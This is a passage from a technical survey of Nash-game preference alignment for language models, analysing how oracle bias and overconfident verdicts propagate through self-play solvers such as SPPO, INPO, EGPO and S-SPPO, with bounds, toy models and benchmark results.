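3. Add and subtract P*(y ≻ π̂) inside the bracket on the right. One part is then the sum of d(y) · [ P̂(y ≻ π̂) − P*(y ≻ π̂) ], which is at most ε times the L1 distance. The other part is the sum of d(y) · d(y′) · P*(y ≻ y′) over all pairs. Here (y, y′) and (y′, y) carry the same weight, and by antisymmetry their probabilities add up to one, so the total is half the square of the sum of d(y), which is zero.
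4. Apply Pinsker's inequality, which says that a KL divergence is at least half the square of the L1 distance. The two divergences on the left therefore add up to at least the full square, so the square of the L1 distance is at most ε/τ times the distance itself.

Dividing by the distance gives

‖π̂ − π*‖₁ ≤ ε/τ.

Without the cancellation in step 3, the difference between the two policies would also appear on the right, and the argument would work only for large τ. Ma and colleagues prove the same kind of bound for a wide class of penalties. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) uses the same cancellation for games with a KL penalty, and its version counts only errors in contests where one player follows the true equilibrium. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves its stability theorem by following the equilibrium along a path from one payoff function to the other. It also gives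 a quicker argument, but that argument bounds the distance only by a multiple of the square root of the error, which is much weaker when the error is small.

Horwitz and colleagues identify the penalised equilibrium with the quantal response equilibrium from economics, in which players choose better moves more often but do not always choose the best one. This helps explain the continuity, because such a player shifts gradually from A to B as A's lead over B shrinks and then reverses.

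The shift is more gradual when τ is larger. In the 51–49 example, suppose the reference policy gives each response half the time. At τ = 0.1, the trained policy gives A 52.5% of the time under P* and 47.5% under the oracle. The L1 distance between the two policies is 0.1, half of what the bound allows. At Munos and colleagues' setting of τ = 0.008, A's share is 78% under P* and 22% under the oracle. The bound is then 2.5, which provides no guarantee because the L1 distance can never exceed 2. At that τ, the bound is useful only if the oracle's worst-case error is below 0.016.

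Below that threshold, the penalty also limits the loss. Let e(y) = P*(y ≻ π̂) − P̂(y ≻ π̂), the amount by which the oracle underrates y against π̂. In the penalised game under P*, the best opponent of π̂ multiplies each of its probabilities by exp(e(y)/τ) and rescales. Its payoff then exceeds one half by

τ · log( average over π̂ of exp(e(y)/τ) ).

Every policy ties with itself under both preference functions, so the errors e(y) average to zero under π̂, and only their spread contributes to this advantage. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded variables with mean zero, shows that the advantage is at most ε²/(2τ), so the gap in the penalised game is at most ε²/τ. For ε = 0.02 and τ = 0.1, that is 0.004, a tenth of 2ε.

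This small number applies to the penalised game, in which a rival is also penalised for leaving the reference policy. Training with a strong penalty leaves a true gap in the unpenalised game even when the oracle is perfect. The gap is about 0.05 with the earlier example's 70–30 preference and τ = 0.1. In a simulation with five competing systems and three voters, Ma and colleagues varied the strength of a different penalty, based on squared probabilities, from 0 to 1. Strengths up to 0.01 made no significant difference to how badly a rival could beat the learned policy, and higher strengths let a rival beat it by slightly more. A penalty can make the policy less sensitive to errors in the oracle without making it harder to beat.

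### One wrong verdict among three responses

An example with three responses, rather than two, can show how an error on one pair affects other responses. Suppose people prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, each with probability 0.6. A then beats both of the others, so the Nash policy under P* always gives A. The oracle is correct about A versus B and B versus C, but it has C beating A with probability 0.9.

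Under the oracle, A beats B by a margin of 0.1, B beats C by 0.1 and C beats A by 0.4. In a loop of three like this, the Nash policy gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so A, B and C get probabilities of 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6. This is an equilibrium because no response gains against it on average. A, for example, gains 0.1 against B with probability 4/6 and loses 0.4 against C with probability 1/6, which averages to zero, and B and C also average zero.

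The oracle's error is in comparing A with C, but the equilibrium puts most of the probability on B. The false margin makes A risky because C appears to beat it badly, and B is the response that beats C. A developer who examined the policy's most probable response and tested the oracle on every pair involving B would find no mistake.

Under the true preferences, the best opponent always answers A. It ties when the policy also answers A, which happens one time in six, and otherwise wins with probability 0.6. Its win rate is therefore about 0.583, and the policy's true gap is 0.167. The oracle underrates A against C by 0.5, so the simple bound is 2ε = 1. The policy answers C only one time in six, so the sharper bound is 2 × 0.5/6 = 0.167, which equals the true gap.

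For comparison, a method that trains against a fixed opponent that gives each response a third of the time would always answer C, because under the same oracle C wins 60% of its contests with this opponent, while B wins 50% and A wins 40%. People prefer either alternative to C with probability 0.6, so the true gap is 0.2. Reward modelling also chooses C if the comparisons are evenly sampled, because Bradley–Terry scores then rank responses by average win rate.

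| Oracle's error | Nash policy (A, B, C) | Its true gap | Best reply to a uniform opponent | Its true gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | A | 0 |
| C beats A at 0.7 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 0.15 | C | 0.2 |
| C beats A at 0.9 | 1/6, 4/6, 1/6 | 0.167 | C | 0.2 |
| C beats A and B at 0.9 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.2 | C | 0.2 |

The mixture limits the damage from a single wrong verdict. Even if the oracle were certain that C beats A, the Nash policy would give C only one time in seven, and its true gap would be 0.171. But this is only a modest improvement over always answering C. Once the loop exists, the policy gives A, the response people like best, at most half the time.

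The last row of the table adds a second error, in which the oracle also prefers C to B with probability 0.9. The oracle's preferences then contain no cycle, and C beats every other response, so the Nash policy always answers C and does no better than the fixed-opponent method. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that the Nash policy spreads its probability over responses that beat each other in a cycle, but puts all of it on a response that beats every other, if one exists. The game therefore hedges against the oracle's errors when they create a cycle, but gives no protection when they make one response beat every other.

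Which case is more likely depends on the kind of error. Suppose ten responses are equally good and the oracle favours one side of each pair at random, independently of the other pairs. The chance that one response beats all the others is then 10/2⁹, about 2%, so the Nash policy almost always mixes. Suppose instead that the oracle adds 0.1 to the win probability of any answer with bullet points, and only one of the ten has them. If people prefer each of the other nine to it with probability below 0.6, the bulleted answer beats them all and the Nash policy always gives it. Hedging is therefore least likely to help against systematic biases.

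Even where preferences form cycles, the Nash policy may mix only a few options. Dudík and colleagues computed Nash policies for more than a million preference tables built from web-search ranking systems and simulated clicks. The great majority of these policies put weight on one or three options, and none on more than five. This suggests that a large set of candidates doesn't by itself produce a broad mixture, though the evidence comes from search rankers rather than chatbot answers.

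The KL penalty also spreads probability across responses, though for a different reason, and it doesn't correct the oracle's error either. With τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the true equilibrium of the three-response game gives A, B and C about 58%, 25% and 17% of the time. If the oracle wrongly gives C a 0.9 probability of beating A, these shares become 13%, 48% and 39%. The penalised policy gives C more than twice as often as the unpenalised one does, and its gap in the true game, measured without the penalty, is slightly larger than the unpenalised policy's, at 0.174.

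### Whether the true equilibrium is the right target

Some researchers doubt that developers should aim for the Nash policy even if the oracle matches P* exactly. Voting theorists call this policy a maximal lottery, and *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) cites a 2016 proof that it is the only randomised voting rule to satisfy a certain pair of consistency axioms. Halpern and colleagues add that, when individual votes follow a Bradley–Terry model, it has the best possible worst-case guarantee on average satisfaction among rules that use only anonymous pairwise votes. But they also note that how strongly people feel can't be inferred from such votes, and that adding near-copies of a response can shift the policy, although exact copies can't. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, object that the policy may always give one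 answer that a majority prefers, in which case offering users several samples adds nothing and the guaranteed win rate stays at about one half. They propose a game with k + 1 players whose equilibrium guarantees a win rate of k/(k + 1) when the user picks the best of k samples. In a driving study by Bhatia and colleagues, 66% of 41 participants preferred a mixture of driving styles to the single style that was the Nash policy. The game excludes this possibility because it assumes that a mixture's win rate is the average of its parts' win rates. That assumption is safer for language models when people judge one response at a time, because they never see the mixture, whereas the study's participants watched a car switch styles during the drive.

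## How self-play accumulates a fixed bias, and what stabilised solvers change

A policy approaches the oracle's equilibrium over many rounds, and a bias in the oracle pushes the policy in the same direction each round. Most runs stop long before they converge, so the bias's effect on the final policy depends on the step size, the number of rounds and the penalties in the update.

### One bias, followed round by round

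Suppose people like a set of responses equally well, but some have an irrelevant feature, such as bullet points. The oracle gives every response with the feature a probability of 1/2 + b of beating any response without it, and gives all other pairs 1/2. If a share s of the current policy's responses have the feature, a response with it has a win rate of 1/2 + (1 − s)b against the policy, and a response without it has a win rate of 1/2 − sb. The feature therefore raises a response's win rate by b, whatever the value of s.

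Because multiplicative weights scales each response's probability by exp(η · win rate), each round multiplies the odds of the feature, s/(1 − s), by exp(ηb), and after T rounds

log-odds(T) = log-odds(0) + ηbT.

With b = 0.1 and η = 5, the log-odds rise by 0.5 per round. A policy that starts with the feature in 5% of its responses has it in 51% after 6 rounds and in 95.5% after 12. Although the log-odds rise steadily, the share changes fastest around 50%, so a developer may notice little in the first few rounds.

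With larger steps, a much smaller bias is enough. At η = 1,000, the value Wu and colleagues used for SPPO, a bias of 0.003 would raise the share from 5% to 95.5% in two rounds if the network fitted its regression targets exactly. A network trained for a limited number of training steps may raise the share by only part of that amount.

So far the feature has done no harm, because people don't care about it. Suppose instead that people prefer responses without it with probability 0.6, while the oracle still gives responses with it a 0.6 probability of winning. Over the same 12 rounds, the duality gap under the oracle falls from 0.19 to 0.01, while the gap under people's actual preferences rises from 0.01 to 0.19. A developer who plots only the oracle's gap would see the run converging well.

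Sampling noise accumulates more slowly than bias. Suppose the estimated advantage of the feature in each round is the bias b plus a fresh random error with standard deviation σ. The errors partly cancel, so after T rounds they shift the log-odds by about ησ√T, while the bias shifts them by ηbT. The bias dominates once T exceeds (σ/b)², which is 9 rounds for σ = 0.3 and b = 0.1. The bias can dominate much sooner if the network learns one general habit of using bullet points, because the noise then averages out over all the prompts in a round. With noise of 0.3 per prompt and 20,000 prompts, σ is about 0.002, and even a bias of 0.01 dominates from the first round.

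Repeated training doesn't have this effect by itself. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that repeated fine-tuning rarely amplified a model's traits. In one set-up, two example traits grew with a sample size of 30 but held steady or faded with larger samples. This corresponds to b = 0 in the toy model, where nothing pushes the log-odds consistently in either direction. The paper names repeated preference optimisation as a plausible route to amplification, since users may favour the same trait every time.

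In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), the model's length-corrected win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 7.58% to 13.13% over four rounds of iterative DPO. Over the same rounds, its implicit preferences became clearly less accurate on tests of honesty and harmlessness. A method that kept the mix of preferred features close to that of the original human data reached 15.24% and improved on both tests. These results are consistent with a bias that builds up over rounds, although the experiment doesn't separate the judge's errors from other causes.

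### Fixed and moving anchors

The multiplicative weights update picks the policy that maximises the win rate against the current policy minus 1/η times the KL divergence from the current policy. This KL penalty already limits how far the policy moves in one round, but the next round's penalty is based on distance from the new policy, so the moves add up.

A penalty of strength τ for leaving the reference policy works differently, because that policy stays fixed. The update for the penalised game changes the log-odds of the feature, L, as follows:

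L(T + 1) = (1 − ητ) · L(T) + ητ · L(0) + ηb.

Each round adds ηb to the feature's log-odds and also moves them back toward their starting value by a fraction ητ of their distance from it. The two changes cancel when that distance is b/τ, so the log-odds stop there. The table shows the feature's share, starting from 5%, with b = 0.1 and η = 5.

| Policies the penalty refers to | Share after 6 rounds | Share after 12 rounds | Limit |
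|---|---|---|---|
| Previous policy only | 51% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Previous and reference, τ = 0.008 | 44% | 87% | nearly 100% |
| Previous and reference, τ = 0.05 | 21% | 27% | 28% |

This toy model has a single feature and exact updates, but it suggests that the penalty in the original Nash-learning experiments was too weak to contain a bias of this size. Munos and colleagues chose τ = 0.008 after trying four values between 0.005 and 0.02.

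A stronger penalty also holds back improvements that people want. If people really prefer correct answers by a margin of 0.1, the log-odds of a correct answer also rise by only 0.1/τ, because the update is the same for a real margin and a false one. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) reports this trade-off in DPO. With unreliable comparisons, training needed a strong penalty to avoid overoptimisation, where further training makes the policy worse by the standard that matters. The same penalty prevented the large updates needed to improve on a weak starting model.

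Some methods update the reference policy on purpose. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) explains that iterative training solves the penalised problem if it keeps the initial policy as the reference, and the problem without the penalty if it replaces the reference with the latest policy every round. In the toy model, each stage that solves the penalised game and then adopts its solution as the new reference adds b/τ to the log-odds of the feature. At τ = 0.05, the first stage raises the feature's share from 5% to 28%, where it would stay with a fixed reference. Updating the reference raises it to 74% after the second stage and 95.5% after the third.

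*TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes the same mechanism in iterative DPO, where a reference model that has absorbed noisy preferences passes its bias to the next round's objective, and adds that such errors may grow progressively. The toy model gives a constant push per round, so faster growth would need another cause, such as an oracle whose errors get worse as the policy moves away from the oracle's training data.

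An update can also use both anchors at once. In each round, the method in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) multiplies the initial policy, raised to the power α, by the current policy, raised to the power 1 − α, and by exp(advantage/β). If the feature brings a false advantage of b, its log-odds level off at b/(αβ) above their starting value. Any positive α therefore limits the increase, but the limit is very high when α is small.

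*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024), by contrast, proposes updating the reference during training to reduce overoptimisation. It focuses on how the DPO loss changes the probabilities of responses as the policy moves away from a fixed reference on a fixed dataset. A moving reference could help with that problem and still let a biased judge push the policy further each round.

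### What the stabilised solvers guarantee

Most work on better solvers aims to stop plain self-play from circling the equilibrium. Their convergence guarantees differ in which policy they cover and which equilibrium that policy approaches.

The oldest kind of convergence guarantee applies to the average of the policies from all rounds, as in SPPO. In the toy model, the average over 12 rounds of multiplicative weights has the feature in 55% of responses, while the last policy has it in 95.5%. The average lags behind the last policy, but it also tends to 100% with more rounds.

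*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also covers the last policy. Its method, INPO, uses the update for the penalised game, which keeps the new policy close to the previous one for stability and close to the reference policy to help avoid reward hacking. INPO also removes one source of error in SPPO, the estimated win rate of each response. It samples pairs from the current policy, queries the oracle only for the winner, and fits a squared loss whose minimiser is the exact next policy. The guarantee assumes that the policy's log-probabilities stay within a fixed distance of the reference policy's. The oracle's bias remains, because the feature still wins too often.

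*Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, presents ONPO, a method that uses optimistic online mirror descent to anticipate the opponent. It keeps two policies. One updates on the latest win rates, and the other takes an extra step from there, based on the assumption that the next round's win rates will be similar. ONPO drops the explicit penalty for leaving the reference policy, on the grounds that its small steps already keep the policy stable. But small steps limit only how far the policy moves in each round. Because a fixed bias is the same every round, the extra step also puts ONPO one round ahead of plain multiplicative weights at the same step size in the toy model.

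Magnetic preference optimization (MPO) moves the reference policy, or "magnet", in stages. In *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) prove that the solutions of successive penalised games approach a Nash policy of the game without the penalty. They want to remove the penalty's effect because the penalised equilibrium may not reflect what people prefer. That reasoning is sound if the preference function is right, but if the function is biased, the penalty also limits how far the bias can move the policy, and moving the magnet removes that limit.

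Extragradient methods take a trial step, look up the win rates at the trial policy, and use them for the real step from the original position. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, prove that the distance to the penalised equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per update. They also cover noisy win rates. If β is the penalty strength (τ here), |Y| the number of possible responses and σ the size of the noise, then

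average KL(π* ‖ π after T updates) ≤ (1 − ηβ)^T · KL(π* ‖ starting policy) + 4σ² · log(3|Y|)/β.

The noise adds a constant and leaves the convergence rate unchanged. The proof assumes that the noise averages to zero given the current policy. With a fixed bias b, which does not average to zero, the algorithm converges just as fast, but to an equilibrium whose log-odds are off by b/β.

| Method | Policy with the guarantee | Equilibrium it approaches | Rate |
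|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | average over rounds | without the penalty | 1/√T |
| Nash-MD | last | with the penalty | 1/T |
| INPO | last | with the penalty | 1/T |
| ONPO | average, and last if the Nash policy is unique | without the penalty | 1/T for the average, constant factor per round for the last |
| MPO | last | without the penalty | constant factor per round within a stage |
| EGPO | last | with the penalty | constant factor per update |

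Every entry in the table refers to the game defined by the preference function that the algorithm queries. Zhou and colleagues state that their framework has no preference modelling and define the function they query as the ground truth. In their experiments, one fine-tuned Gemma model with 2 billion parameters supplied the preferences for training and also scored the results. EGPO's best policy beat the reference policy 77.4% of the time and also beat the policies from all the other methods. Because the preference function is correct by definition, these results test only the solver and give no evidence about what happens when the preference function is wrong.

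In the toy model, Nash-MD, INPO and EGPO follow exactly the same path if they use the same η and τ. They differ in which opponent supplies the win rates, but the feature's advantage is b against every opponent. The choice of opponent matters when preferences form cycles, because the best move then depends on what the opponent does.

The proven convergence rates can also be very slow at realistic settings. For Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), or 125,000/(T + 1) at τ = 0.008. ONPO's bound on the duality gap of the average policy is 4√D/T, where D is the largest possible KL divergence from the starting policy. A policy that always gives the same answer of a few hundred tokens has a divergence of roughly 100. With D = 100, ONPO's bound falls below 1 only after 40 rounds, and the corresponding bound for plain mirror descent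 only after 1,600. Developers typically run about three rounds. EGPO's step size must be below about 1/(2|Y|), where |Y| is the number of possible responses. With 1,000 possible responses and β = 0.05, the first term in its bound takes some 28,000 updates to halve. These are worst-case bounds, and the methods may do much better in practice.

### Regret when the feedback is corrupted

Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2025), in *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games*, study two-player zero-sum games in which the payoffs a player observes differ from the true ones. They distinguish this corruption, which need not average to zero, from zero-mean noise. The largest payoff error in each round, summed over all rounds, is at most C. They measure each player's *regret*, the amount by which the best fixed strategy in hindsight would have outscored the player. When both players have low regret, their average play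 is close to a Nash equilibrium.

Their optimistic algorithm adapts its step size to how much the observed payoffs change. With no corruption, its total regret stays below a constant that doesn't depend on the number of rounds. With corrupted payoffs, regret measured with the observed payoffs grows only as √C, but the bound on regret measured with the true payoffs has an additional term proportional to C.

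A frozen oracle with an error of ε in some response's win rate uses ε of the budget every round, so C = εT. If ε = 0.03 and we ignore constants and logarithms, the √C term is 0.017 per round after 100 rounds and 0.0017 after 10,000, while the term proportional to C stays at 0.03. The algorithm therefore approaches an equilibrium of the game it observes, but its loss in the true game remains on the order of ε, consistent with the earlier bound of δ + 2ε on the true gap.

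The right score depends on the source of the discrepancy. Tsuchiya and colleagues recommend scoring with the true payoffs when something interferes with the signal before it reaches the player, and with the observed payoffs when the game itself has changed. An oracle's bias is an example of the first case, because misreporting people's preferences doesn't change them.

Their theory also covers players who deviate from the strategy the algorithm prescribes. A player's own deviations add to its regret in proportion to their size, while the opponent's add only in proportion to the square root of their size. In language-model training, a regression step that misses its target is such a deviation. In self-play it affects both sides, because the same network plays both.

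They prove matching lower bounds for several of these results, but not for the term proportional to C when only the payoffs are corrupted. Their theorems therefore don't show that every algorithm must incur this term, though a more basic argument shows that it must when the bias is fixed.

### Why a better solver can't detect the bias

Populations with different preferences can produce the same oracle. In one population, 60% of people prefer answers with bullet points. In another, only 40% do, but they make up 60% of the annotators. In both cases 60% of the labels favour bullet points, so the trained oracle predicts that bullet points are preferred with probability 0.6.

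1. During training, the solver receives prompts, policies, random numbers and the verdicts of P̂. It receives nothing from P*.
2. Both populations are compatible with the same P̂.
3. The solver's inputs have the same distribution in both cases, so its output does too.
4. The two populations want different policies. The first wants bullet points in every answer and the second wants them in none, so any policy that is close to ideal for one is far from ideal for the other.

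Changing the solver alone therefore cannot make it do well for both populations. A modified solver can converge faster, stop cycling, or have a guarantee for its last policy instead of the average, but it will still return the same policy for both. Because the populations differ by a fixed amount in every round, true regret grows in proportion to T for at least one of them. Researchers can turn this construction into a numerical lower bound once they specify what data the oracle learned from.

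The first step holds even though the solver also has access to the reference policy, which carries information about people because it learned from human writing. If it rarely uses bullet points, for example, people may not want many. A fixed anchor uses this information by discouraging large changes in general. But the reference policy is the same in both cases, so it can limit how far the solver moves without showing which population is the real one.

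The second step has exceptions, because some errors are visible in P̂ itself. No population's preferences can violate antisymmetry, so if the oracle's outputs on a pair violate it, a solver could flag the pair without asking anyone. A cycle is weaker evidence of error, since real populations can have cyclic preferences. A consistent bias toward bullet points can't be detected from P̂ alone, because many populations could prefer them.

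*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SPPO and INPO as imitation, in which the policy learns a reward that separates preferred responses from rejected ones and then moves towards the preferred ones. Both methods in effect use a regulariser that keeps this reward within fixed limits, which makes training more stable. But the limits apply to each round, and if an oracle always labels the same kind of response as preferred, the policy is given that kind to imitate every time.

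### What a slower or more stable solver can still do

A solver that hasn't converged might act as a form of early stopping. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how, in training against a fixed reward model, the learned reward usually keeps improving while the true reward improves at first and then often declines. Poor convergence is therefore an advantage if the run stops near the peak in true reward.

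The toy model reproduces this when it has both a good and a bad feature. Suppose half of the starting policy's answers are correct and, independently, 5% have bullet points. The oracle favours each feature by 0.1, and the effects are additive. People also favour correct answers by 0.1 but dislike bullet points by the same margin. With η = 5, the trained policy's win rates against the starting policy are as follows.

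| Round | According to the oracle | According to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 54.6% | 51.8% |
| 6 | 59.2% | 49.9% |
| 12 | 64.0% | 45.9% |

Correct answers are common from the start, so the early rounds quickly make them more common, and bullet points catch up later. The best round to stop at is round 3, but the oracle's column doesn't show this. If people also liked bullet points, the best of these rounds would be round 12. Early stopping helps when human votes on the policies from different rounds determine when to stop. Without such votes, a slow solver stops at an arbitrary point, and a faster one passes the peak sooner.

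A second objection is that solver error can be larger than oracle error, in which case the solver should be fixed first. In the three-rater loop, plain self-play may end on a policy that almost always answers A, which has a true gap of about 1/3 even with a perfect oracle. A stable solver reaches the even mixture instead, and an oracle error of 0.02 on each pair then adds at most 0.04 to the gap.

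Experiments with judges that played no part in training also favour the stabilised solvers. Munos and colleagues used PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger model than their oracle, to compare summaries from their policies. A policy trained against a mixture that gave the reference policy a weight of 12.5% beat the pure self-play policy 59.2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues trained SPPO and INPO with the same preference model, and INPO scored 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 against SPPO's 32.8%. INPO's score dropped to 37.6% when they replaced the preference model with a Bradley–Terry reward model, so the choice of oracle mattered too.

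Moving the anchor can also help if the oracle's preferences point in the right direction. In a safety experiment, Wang and colleagues scored MPO's answers with a separate cost model, on which lower scores mean safer answers. The average cost fell from 6.37 before training to −3.76, −8.96 and −11.38 after successive rounds. In an ablation, keeping the reference policy fixed throughout gave clearly worse results. Their oracle had been trained partly on safety comparisons from the same family as the test prompts, so it was probably reliable on them. A small bias also has little time to build up in three rounds.

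Asking people again between rounds changes the problem more fundamentally, because it gives the solver new information about P*. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this with a "gold" reward model in place of people, training a new reward model in each iteration before optimising the policy again. Overoptimisation shrank as the reward models came closer to the gold one, but some remained, and the gains levelled off after about three iterations. Restarting each iteration from the base policy was the most robust choice, although it left less room for improvement. In the toy model, a restart resets the log-odds of the feature to their initial value, so biases from earlier reward models can't add up.

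## Overconfident verdicts on near-identical responses

SPPO uses the win rate as a regression target, so the size of the margin sets the size of the update. A method that uses only which response won would treat probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55 the same way. With Wu and colleagues' η of 1,000, a win rate of 0.95 gives a target log-ratio of 450, and a win rate of 0.55 gives one of 50. At the start of a round, when the new policy still equals the old one, the gradient is proportional to the margin, so it is nine times as large for the first response as for the second. An oracle that picks every winner correctly can therefore still spoil training if it gives large margins to pairs that people can hardly tell apart.

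### Calibrated on average, wrong on similar pairs

An oracle is *calibrated* if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so people should prefer the first response in 70% of the pairs to which it gives 0.7. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between predicted probability and observed frequency. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to reward models that had to pick the best of four responses. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the link was weakest for mathematics and for instructions with precise constraints. The paper suggests that confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in these tasks because a small slip can make the whole answer fail.

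Developers can calibrate a model with labelled data. *WildReward* (2026) fits the curve σ(a · score difference + b) on half of a benchmark and reports a calibration error below 3% on the other half. An oracle for a preference game would need b = 0, because any other value breaks antisymmetry. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an error of 5.18% for its best model, against 26.72% for the baseline. However, these errors are for ratings of bad, normal and good, not for win probabilities. Li and colleagues tested something closer to what SPPO needs. They had judges predict how often one Gemma model would beat another on 900 prompts, then compared the predictions with the win rate from human votes. Fine-tuning the judges on preference distributions brought their predictions closer to the human win rate.

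An oracle can have a low calibration error and still be overconfident on near-identical responses, because calibration error averages over pairs. Suppose an oracle predicts, for every pair in a group, that people prefer the first response with probability 0.8. In a quarter of the pairs the responses are nearly the same and people split evenly, and in the rest people prefer the first response with probability 0.9. The average is 0.8, so the oracle is perfectly calibrated on the group, yet it overstates the probability by 0.3 on every near-identical pair. No rescaling curve can fix this, since it would map both kinds of pair to the same number, so the correction needs more information about the pair.

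Reward models react to differences that shouldn't matter. *reWordBench* (2025) altered the inputs of a standard benchmark in ways that preserved the correct ranking. Changing a few words could reverse a model's preference, and changing only the format of mathematical answers could lower accuracy from above 95% to 73%. The paper proposes training the reward model to give similar scores to an input and its paraphrase.

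### Shrinking the margin by similarity

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, correct the oracle's verdicts during self-play without changing the oracle itself. They studied PairRM, the small preference model that Wu and colleagues had used as the oracle. They embedded each response with a small text encoder and defined the semantic similarity S of two responses as the cosine similarity of their embeddings, with negative values set to zero. PairRM often gave large margins to pairs with a similarity above 0.9. The pattern held with two other encoders.

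SPPO trains only on the highest- and lowest-scoring of its five responses, which probably makes this worse. If all five are equally good, but their estimated win rates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest and lowest estimates will differ by about 0.23 on average. At η = 1,000, that puts the two responses' targets about 230 apart. But Chen and colleagues didn't collect human votes on the similar pairs, so their plots show PairRM's high confidence on these pairs but not its error rate.

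Their correction multiplies the margin by one minus the similarity:

P_c(y ≻ y′) = 1/2 + (1 − S) · (P̂(y ≻ y′) − 1/2).

The correction changes a verdict of 0.95 at similarity 0.9 to 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.545. If the verdict were the response's win rate, the response's target would fall from 450 to 45. The winner stays the same for any similarity below one. The correction could also weaken a bias towards formatting. If a bulleted answer and its plain version have a similarity of 0.9, a false advantage of 0.1 for the bullets shrinks to 0.01.

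The second component of S-SPPO is a loss term that pushes the policy's internal representations of the two responses apart. Chen and colleagues worry that if the correction pulls many targets towards one half, the policy will get too little signal to tell responses apart, and its representations of different responses will merge. The term is the inner product of the network's final hidden states for the two responses, each scaled to length one, multiplied by a weight λ. Results were best for λ between about 0.1 and 1 and worsened at larger values, perhaps because two good answers to the same prompt should have similar representations.

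The additions have little overhead. One round on Llama-3-8B took about 66 minutes with or without them, and peak memory during training rose from 67.0 to 72.8 gigabytes.

### Three rounds on Llama-3-8B

Chen and colleagues kept the set-up of the original SPPO work. In MT-Bench, a language model grades answers to 80 two-turn conversations on a scale of 1 to 10. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 measure win rates against a fixed opponent, and the AlpacaEval figures below are corrected for length.

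| Llama-3-8B | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, SPPO | 8.01 | 7.97 | 7.93 |
| MT-Bench, S-SPPO | 8.03 | 8.21 | 8.22 |
| Arena-Hard, SPPO | 31.0 | 30.1 | 29.8 |
| Arena-Hard, S-SPPO | 30.0 | 30.6 | 31.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, SPPO | 31.73 | 35.15 | 38.77 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, S-SPPO | 31.33 | 37.07 | 40.95 |
| Average length in characters, SPPO | 1,962 | 2,021 | 2,066 |
| Average length in characters, S-SPPO | 2,114 | 2,208 | 2,287 |

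Chen and colleagues describe plain SPPO's decline on Arena-Hard as a severe collapse, which seems too strong for a drop of 1.2 points. The drop of 0.08 on MT-Bench equals a loss of one point on about 13 of 160 answers. It comes entirely from the second turn, where the score fell from 7.73 to 7.49, while the first-turn score rose slightly. The policy may have become worse at follow-up questions for reasons unrelated to near-identical pairs. On AlpacaEval, plain SPPO gained seven points over the same rounds. With Mistral-7B as the policy, plain SPPO improved from the first round to the third on all three benchmarks.

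S-SPPO finishes ahead on every benchmark for both models, and this consistency counts in its favour. But the leads are modest, and longer answers may explain part of them. In the last round on Llama-3-8B, S-SPPO leads on AlpacaEval by 6.7 points in raw win rate but only 2.2 after length correction.

The ablation also uses length-corrected AlpacaEval scores, from a different judge, which is why its numbers are higher than those in the table above.

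| Correction of margins | Separation of representations | Score after round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 44.79 |
| yes | no | 46.16 |
| no | yes | 45.20 |
| yes | yes | 47.46 |

Correcting the margins alone accounts for a gain of 1.37 points. Some of this gain could come from differences between training runs, because the first row scores the SPPO model released by its developers, while Chen and colleagues trained the other three models. Such differences can exceed a point. In an independent replication, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2025, *RSPO*) retrained SPPO on Mistral-7B with its default settings and scored 1.57, 1.49 and 0.64 points above the published results in the three rounds.

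Another control would be plain SPPO with a smaller η. Two answers to the same prompt are usually similar, so the correction shrinks most margins somewhat. If the typical similarity were 0.7, the average effect would be much like lowering η from 1,000 to 300. The ablations vary the two components, the encoder and λ, but not η, so they don't show that similarity is what matters.

### Other reasons for a decline

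Performance declines more clearly when SPPO runs for longer. Tang and colleagues extended it to nine rounds on Mistral-7B. The model's length-corrected AlpacaEval score peaked at 29.17 in round 3, fell to 22.94 in round 8 and ended at 24.47, while the average answer grew from 1,802 to 3,402 characters. They attribute this to overoptimisation of PairRM.

Tang and colleagues added a penalty to the SPPO loss for moving away from the reference policy and left PairRM's verdicts uncorrected. After three rounds, Llama-3-8B scored 43.66 with the penalty, compared with 38.77 for plain SPPO and 40.95 for S-SPPO. Mistral-7B scored 35.44, compared with 28.53 and 30.84. They tried several kinds and strengths of penalty and reported the best, which inflates the result somewhat. Even so, their method ignores similarity between responses and gained more than S-SPPO, which is built around it, so overconfidence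 on near-identical pairs is unlikely to be the main limit on SPPO's performance.

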